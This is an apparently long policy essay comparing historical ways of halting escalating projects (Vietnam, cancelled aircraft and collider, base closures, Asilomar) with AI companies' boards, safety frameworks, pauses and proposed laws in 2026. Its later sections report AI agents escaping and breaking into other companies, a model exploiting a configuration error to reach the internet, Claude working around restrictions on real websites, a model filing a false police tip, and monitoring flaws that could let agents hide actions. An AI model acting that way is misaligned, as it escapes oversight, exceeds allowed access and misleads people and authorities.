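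On 25 March a group of former officials and generals, known as the Wise Men, met in Washington for briefings on the war. Most had backed Johnson's policy in November. A general told them that 80,000 of the enemy had been killed, that conservatively three had been wounded for each one killed, and that the enemy had at most 240,000 regular soldiers. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, worked out that this made 320,000 killed or wounded. By Clifford's account, he then asked, "Who the hell is there left for us to be fighting?" The figures could have been right, because many wounded men return to duty, but then they were a poor measure of how close the enemy was to defeat.

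The next day McGeorge Bundy summed up the majority view for Johnson, crediting it to Dean Acheson, Harry Truman's former secretary of state. The majority thought the United States could not do the job in the time it had left and should begin to disengage. Generals Omar Bradley and Maxwell Taylor and the diplomat Robert Murphy disagreed. Johnson was surprised and said he would find out what the briefers had told the group.

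The briefings probably did less to change Acheson's mind than this suggests. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968) shows that on 14 March he had already proposed a careful, factual study of the past year in Vietnam. Ginsburgh records that Acheson wanted the study to lead to a gradual disengagement.

By 28 March the plan had shrunk to the 13,500 support troops. On 30 March Johnson also dropped most of the planned reserve call-up, telling his advisers "I'm just worn down on it", according to the State Department's account. The following evening he announced on television that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam, that he wanted talks, and that he would not run for re-election.

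The administration didn't expect much from the bombing halt. A cable to American ambassadors the night before said that Hanoi would probably denounce it, freeing the United States to resume bombing. The cable added that the country was giving up nothing serious in the meantime, since bad weather would limit bombing in the far north for about four weeks anyway. Officials had chosen the halt partly because it gave up little and was easy to reverse, but Hanoi surprised Washington three days later by agreeing to contacts, which became the start of negotiations.

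### What changed Johnson's course?

Because Clifford was new, he could ask basic questions without having to defend earlier answers. But many civilians under him had doubted the war before he came. Johnson complained to Senator Richard Russell that nearly all the leading civilians McNamara had brought in wanted to surrender. Clifford gave these civilians a route to the president that they had lacked. Some advisers who had supported escalation also turned against it. Bundy, who had recommended the bombing in 1965, now wanted to disengage, although Taylor, who had urged Kennedy to send troops in 1961, did not.

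Bad news from the battlefield at first led officials to send more troops. It discouraged escalation only once they considered it alongside the cost of the next step. On 26 March Johnson said the full troop request would cost $15 billion. He expected a deficit of up to $30 billion, couldn't get Congress to raise taxes and feared for the dollar.

The effect of public opinion is harder to separate from that of the other pressures, because Tet, the leak and the New Hampshire result came so close together. Johnson blamed the leaks, the troop request and the Kennedys for what he called the loss of support for the war. He also told Wheeler that he would give Westmoreland the 206,000 men "if he said he needed them and if we could get them". Wheeler replied that the generals would settle for the 13,500 and some air squadrons. Johnson had run out of ways to pay for more of the war, and the generals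 had stopped insisting, so he may have stopped escalating without coming to think the war was a mistake.

Deciding not to run again also freed Johnson from the fear of losing office, which drives the leader in the earlier model to gamble. But he announced in the same speech that he would limit the war, so it's hard to know whether the decision to leave made that easier or the war persuaded him to leave.

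The speech limited the war but did not end it. American troop numbers kept rising until they peaked at about 539,000 in June 1969, five months after Richard Nixon took office.

### The slow exit and the power of money

Nixon, the new president, reversed the troop build-up but still wanted to avoid defeat. He brought the troops home in stages. About 415,000 remained in June 1970, 239,000 a year later and 47,000 in June 1972. The last left in March 1973, five years after Johnson's speech. During the withdrawal, Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia, sent troops into it, supported a South Vietnamese invasion of Laos and mined Haiphong harbour.

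Betts thinks antiwar protest had a modest effect. It may have led Nixon to withdraw faster, leave Cambodia early and end the draft, but it did not stop him from bombing North Vietnam in 1972. Many Americans wanted to get out without losing, and Nixon's mixture of withdrawals and attacks suited them. Protesters were also unpopular. In a 1968 survey that asked people to rate groups out of 100, a third gave the protesters zero.

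Congress could have ended the war by refusing to pay for it. It did so late and in pieces, as Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* sets out:

| Measure | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper-Church, first version, 1970 | Barred money for keeping American forces in Cambodia after 1 July | Passed the Senate 58–37; the House set it aside |
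| McGovern-Hatfield, 1970 | Capped troops in Vietnam at 280,000 after April 1971, with the rest to leave by the end of that year | The Senate rejected it 55–39 |
| Cooper-Church, final version, January 1971 | Barred money for sending ground troops or advisers into Cambodia | Became law six months after the troops had left; bombing continued |
| Repeal of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, January 1971 | Withdrew the 1964 authority to use force | Became law; the war went on for two more years |
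| Spending laws of 1 July 1973 | Barred money for combat in, over or off the shores of Indochina after 15 August | Bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date |
| Case-Church, October 1973 | Barred American forces from renewed combat there unless Congress specifically authorised the money | Became law |

The 1973 cut-off worked partly because it set a date and was attached to money the government needed. Nixon had vetoed an earlier ban in June, and the House had failed to override him. But the new financial year began on 1 July, so he needed new spending laws, and he accepted a compromise that let him bomb for six more weeks. Watergate had also weakened him. Above all, American troops and prisoners were home by then, so nobody could accuse members of Congress of cutting off soldiers in the field.

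The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* describes funding limits as much more effective than the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law meant to give Congress more control over the use of force. In Vietnam, though, funding limits mainly kept the United States from returning to the war. Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president "swift and severe retaliatory action" if the North broke the peace agreement, but after the funding cutoff took effect in August 1973, no president could keep that promise without Congress's approval.

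American leaders never expected North Vietnam to give up its aim of taking the South, which it achieved in 1975. The United States stopped anyway. It could stop because the South Vietnamese suffered most of the harm from that defeat, and the wider disaster that Dean Rusk had predicted for America did not follow.

### Two machines that Congress cancelled

In 1971 Congress ended a project to build an American supersonic airliner. Boeing was developing it mostly with public money, and the government had spent more than $800 million without getting a finished prototype. Nixon wanted to continue, but the House voted narrowly against him, and on 24 March the Senate did too, by 51 votes to 46.

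Foreign rivals were certain to continue even if the United States cancelled its supersonic airliner. The Soviet Tu-144 had first flown in 1968 and the British and French Concorde in 1969, and supporters of the American project warned that the country would lose sales and jobs to them. Opponents replied that private investors would pay for the aircraft if it had good prospects. They also objected to sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a White House review that advised cancelling the project, testified against it even though the administration was keeping his report secret.

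Supporters tried to revive the project that May, and the House agreed. But Boeing's chairman said restarting would add at least $500 million to the cost, and the Senate refused. The two-month halt had made it expensive to resume, which helped the project's opponents.

In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 54-mile underground ring in Texas for smashing protons together. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. The government had already spent about $2 billion, and workers had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. The House voted to cancel the project in June, but the Senate voted to keep it. The Senate gave way after the House rejected the project again in October, by 282 votes to 143.

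Both projects had large sunk costs, but most of the people voting had not chosen to start them. More than 100 House members in 1993 were newly elected, and many had promised to cut the deficit. Finishing the collider would also have cost more than four times what the government had already spent, whereas the imaginary plane that students wanted to finish was already 90% complete. After the government chose Texas as the site, politicians from other states that had hoped to host the collider had less reason to support it.

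Congress sometimes counts sunk costs in a project's favor. In 1981 a senator defended the half-built Tennessee-Tombigbee canal by saying that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already invested, and the canal went ahead. In 1993 the House saved the space station by a single vote, the day before its first vote that year to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider. The station had already cost several times as much as the collider and had contractors in many more states, so it's hard to tell whether members saved it because of past spending or because of jobs.

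The collider's main rival, the European laboratory CERN, went ahead with its plans for a similar machine and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. American physicists lost prestige and years of work, but they could join CERN's experiments and read its results. In both cases, Congress could let a rival win because losing was bearable. Someone who thinks that losing the AI race would be as bad as a catastrophe won't be much reassured by either case.

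### Sharing the blame for closing bases

Politicians find it much harder to stop spending in their own districts. In 1977 Congress made the Pentagon give notice and study the environmental effects before closing a large military base. The Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade, although it had more bases than it needed. Members of Congress protected their own bases and helped colleagues protect theirs.

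In 1988 Congress gave the job of choosing which military bases to close to an independent commission. Under the version it adopted in 1990, the Pentagon first decides what forces it needs, then proposes a list of bases to close. The commission holds hearings and can change the list. The president must accept or reject the whole list, though he can send it back once for changes. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting the entire list within 45 days.

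This stops members from trading favours to take bases off the list one at a time. If a list closes 30 bases, the members who represent them have a strong reason to oppose it, but most of the House gains from the savings. A member can campaign for a local base, vote against the list and blame the commission. In the earlier model, the commission reduces L, the leader's personal loss from stopping. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases, and Congress never voted down a list.

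The arrangement depends on politicians believing that nobody can bypass it. In 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted the commission's list but tried to keep jobs at two air force depots, in California and Texas, by giving the work to private contractors. Many Republicans thought he was protecting states he needed in the next election, and Congress allowed no further round until 2005.

Nobody expected a rival to gain from these closures, because the Pentagon had already decided the size of its forces. A commission could also share the blame for pausing an AI project, but it would not remove the fear that somebody else would continue.

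### A pause in genetic engineering

Biologists faced that problem in 1974, soon after they had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one of his experiments after a colleague warned that it might put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in people. In July he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

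Several signatories were leaders in the field, so they were giving up a chance to do the work first. As far as anyone knows, other researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that grew stricter with the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they would still not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

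Scientists could expect their rivals to stop. Few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on a handful of public funders. A researcher who cheated would gain little without publishing, and publishing would reveal the cheating. No one had a product to sell yet. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next.

Asilomar did not bind everyone. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda. Mutual trust worked among scientists who wanted credit for their discoveries, but it could not restrain a state that wanted to hide them.

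The feared accidents did not happen, and regulators later relaxed the rules. In hindsight, the pause looks like a small sacrifice, but it is unclear whether scientists would have kept to it for years if the danger had proved real.

### A project that outlived its rival

The physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, in early 1944. Like Leo Szilárd, he worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. That November, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. When Rotblat heard late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave and was gone by Christmas.

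His departure did not slow the project. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his reasons could not influence them. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

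Nobody expected Japan to build an atomic bomb in time, and the Soviet Union was years away from one. But the money already spent on the American project had become a political danger. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested asking a few outside scientists to review the project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, saw no need and told Roosevelt that practically every physicist of standing was already working on it.

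## What could stop escalation at AI companies, and has any of it worked?

AI companies present the same difficulty Stimson faced, because most people who could judge a frontier company's work from outside already do similar work for a living, many of them at its rivals. The company's directors still have to judge that work, and they can at least dismiss the chief executive.

### Directors and trustees

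On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. On paper, they were almost ideally placed to stop a project. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, and most held no shares. But they gave the public no example of what Altman had hidden.

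Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also due to have a chance to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. A mass departure is the hardest threat for a company to ignore, and this one brought Altman back as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

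The directors weren't trying to pause AI development, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had tried. They might have kept more of the staff by explaining themselves. Still, a board can't run a lab without researchers, and these researchers could take their knowledge to a rich company within days.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission on safety and security, and that a safety committee could halt a release. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, knows the technical problems far better than most directors could. It is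 unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving the new version of Astra that October.

Anthropic shares the power to choose directors with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. By his reading, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left. This is the wrong order for stopping an escalation, because in the civil wars Prorok studied, the leaders who had been there from the start were the ones who fought on.

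Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Anthropic is profitable and will pay over many years, so it isn't in the position of the company that built Shoreham. But it has told investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, so a director who voted to stop would be voting against the plan Anthropic is presenting to shareholders.

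### Rules that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which safeguards each level of AI capability requires. It is the closest thing a frontier company has to a stopping rule. But a rule that a company sets for itself may do little to prevent escalation. In Boulding's experiments, executives who set their own stopping rule at a product's launch escalated nearly as much as those who had none.

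Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up scaling.

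On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and that one executive saw no sense in binding the company "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic kept one promise of delay, which applies if its leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The leaders make both judgements themselves, and in a close race they can nearly always find a measure on which they are behind.

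An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post correctly points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether the company had benefited from that impression. It also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the old commitments. Newcomers tend to be more willing to drop a predecessor's commitments, which helps when the commitment is to a failing loan, but in this case it was a commitment to stop.

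OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have gone through similar revisions.

| Company | An early condition for stopping | A later version | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready | 2026: no automatic pause; regular risk reports, some with outside review | Promises a delay only if it thinks it is leading and the risk is significant |
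| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model that still poses "critical" risk after safeguards | April 2025: halt at "critical" capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after saying so publicly |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back development or deployment, or add other measures, if safeguards aren't ready | September 2025: review the safety case before release, and before large internal use of models that could automate AI research | May follow the framework only if others adopt similar ones |

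The last column matters most in a race. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may loosen its requirements, and Google DeepMind then has a better reason to loosen its own. An escape clause is reasonable for any single company, since pausing alone might achieve little. But while the clauses let a company relax its precautions when a rival goes ahead, none requires it to strengthen them when a rival stops. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, though this is a weaker commitment than a rule.

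### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's rewritten policy had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the threshold for AI-accelerated research works and how Anthropic came to announce that it had met that threshold.

Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model doesn't seem close to this. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

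The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the independent evaluator, read an unredacted copy and thought the public version understated it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, which over a year is about 11 days of baseline progress short of a doubling. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

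Anthropic's account then changed twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

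Anthropic did not pause. It said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. At this stage its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch both staff and AI systems for suspicious behaviour, more ambitious security research, and systematic checks of alignment. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Investors learned of the decision because the company was selling shares, and companies that hide important risks from buyers can be punished under securities law.

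This record has some merits. Counting expected acceleration is sensible, because a company that waited for finished models to prove it would be acting months after the research that caused it. An outside reviewer also saw the private report and disagreed in public. But crossing the boundary led only to more monitoring and reports, whereas in a drug trial it leads to a recommendation to stop. METR also couldn't publish some of the most useful evidence, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic feared that it would help other developers.

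### Pauses that lasted days or weeks

OpenAI has stopped some of its training at least twice, both times because of accidents. It decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. The agents that escaped in July had broken into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios. During the August slowdown, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Concerns about alignment as well as security had also slowed its releases, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*.

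Altman also told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab that stops a training run can use the chips to serve customers, so a pause may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

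The second pause came later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

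Training resumed on 1 October, but outsiders did not learn this until 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, which would mean it began several days before the announcement. According to Condon, OpenAI made the decision on 25 September, which would make the pause six days long.

OpenAI used the pause to bar its training systems from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Earlier in the year, the two groups had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched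 every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

These pauses are the best evidence that a frontier company will stop for a while without a law or an agreement. Like the moratorium on genetic engineering, each covered only part of the work and was meant to solve a problem that scientists could name. But the biologists resumed under rules that about 150 people had debated, and funders then enforced similar ones, whereas OpenAI judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. A pause can also make the next step easier to defend, even if no one intends it to. McGeorge Bundy expected the bombing pause in December 1965 to have this effect.

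Anthropic's main halt of the autumn was narrower. On 9 October, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though training could continue.

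A company can react to an accident only once it has found it, as one of those incidents shows. In July a small Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went into the spam folder. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the incident took two months to come to light and reach the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". A more capable model might leave fewer traces.

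### Limits that several companies could share

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a measurement that rival labs could use to set common limits. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

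Models with lower perplexity predict text better, and models that predict better are generally more capable. Labs could therefore agree not to train a model below a set perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can learn from them where the company stands.

Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first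 limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki said in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on its main monitoring method was already declining, so a strict reading of the proposal might put the first limit very close to where OpenAI is now. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports that Altman also argued for a demanding standard, telling a UN Security Council briefing that developers should defer training unless they could make such a case. OpenAI hasn't said whether its restart in October would have met that standard.

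On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would give labs a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure, since a lab near the limit would want its model to look slightly worse at predicting text than it was, which is much easier than making a model look better.

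Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers a rough estimate of how much AI would still progress under a limit on the first stage of training. Among models with published weights and the same perplexity, scores on a combined capability index still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, 12 months of progress would take at most about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov stresses that this is far from certain, since labs that could no longer improve the first stage would work harder on everything else.

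Slowing progress by nearly half would still be worth a lot to anyone who needs time for safety research. Pachocki disclosed commercially sensitive data, and a rival disclosed similar data within two weeks. In the AI race experiment, the best predictor of a player's risky move was a risky move by the other player, which gives some hope that restraint can spread the same way. However, publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and neither company has yet said it will hold back a particular run because of this measure.

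Antitrust law may discourage AI companies from going further together. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break it, even if they mean well. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one, which is a fair answer to any company that uses antitrust law as an excuse to wait.

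Pachocki's plan partly avoids the antitrust problem because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab could adopt the limits on its own. A lab that acts alone faces less legal risk, but it has no assurance that the others will accept the same limits, and shared limits were meant to provide that assurance. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November, *AI & Antitrust*, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could at least clarify which conversations between companies are legally safe. A law that set the limits would do more, because the companies wouldn't need to reach an agreement with each other.

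### What governments can already do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding, but each company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter a company with $131 billion.

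The European rules are stronger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026. They also cover what a company sells in Europe, so they might not reach a model it uses only in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would start.

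Governments can interrupt a frontier company. Anthropic suspended access to two of its strongest models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls, though officials weren't trying to slow AI development. Neither company's safety policy is known to have kept a finished model from customers who already had it for that long.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in when the government would step in:

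- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a model against.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions that nobody intended.

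Of the available proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what worked in other fields. Its evaluators would resemble a drug trial's monitoring committee more than any company director does, because they would have direct access to the work and no financial stake in the outcome. A regulator would take some of the blame for stopping, as the commission that closed military bases did. A limit on growth would apply to every American company at once, so no chief executive would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. Liability would instead make a company pay for more of the harm it risks, but it is a poor deterrent against disasters so large that no company could pay for them, or that would leave nobody to sue.

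Requiring approval before release also has a gap, because models can do harm before then. One of the models that broke into other companies in July was a prototype that OpenAI had not released.

Companies that ask for regulation don't always support it when legislators propose it. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has been willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants slower development only if it applies to the whole industry.

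The larger obstacle is the administration's belief that China would carry on even if the United States slowed down. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on keeping it safe. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and he meant to keep it that way. But a long lead puts a country in the best position to slow down. It could give up part of the lead to work on safety and still be ahead while inspectors and diplomats found out whether China would slow down too. Congress gave up the American supersonic airliner when rivals were already flying theirs, but it thought the country could bear to lose that race, and few people in Washington seem to think the same about AI.

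The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it this month, they would begin in about June 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks an AI model will probably have trained its own successor by the end of that year.
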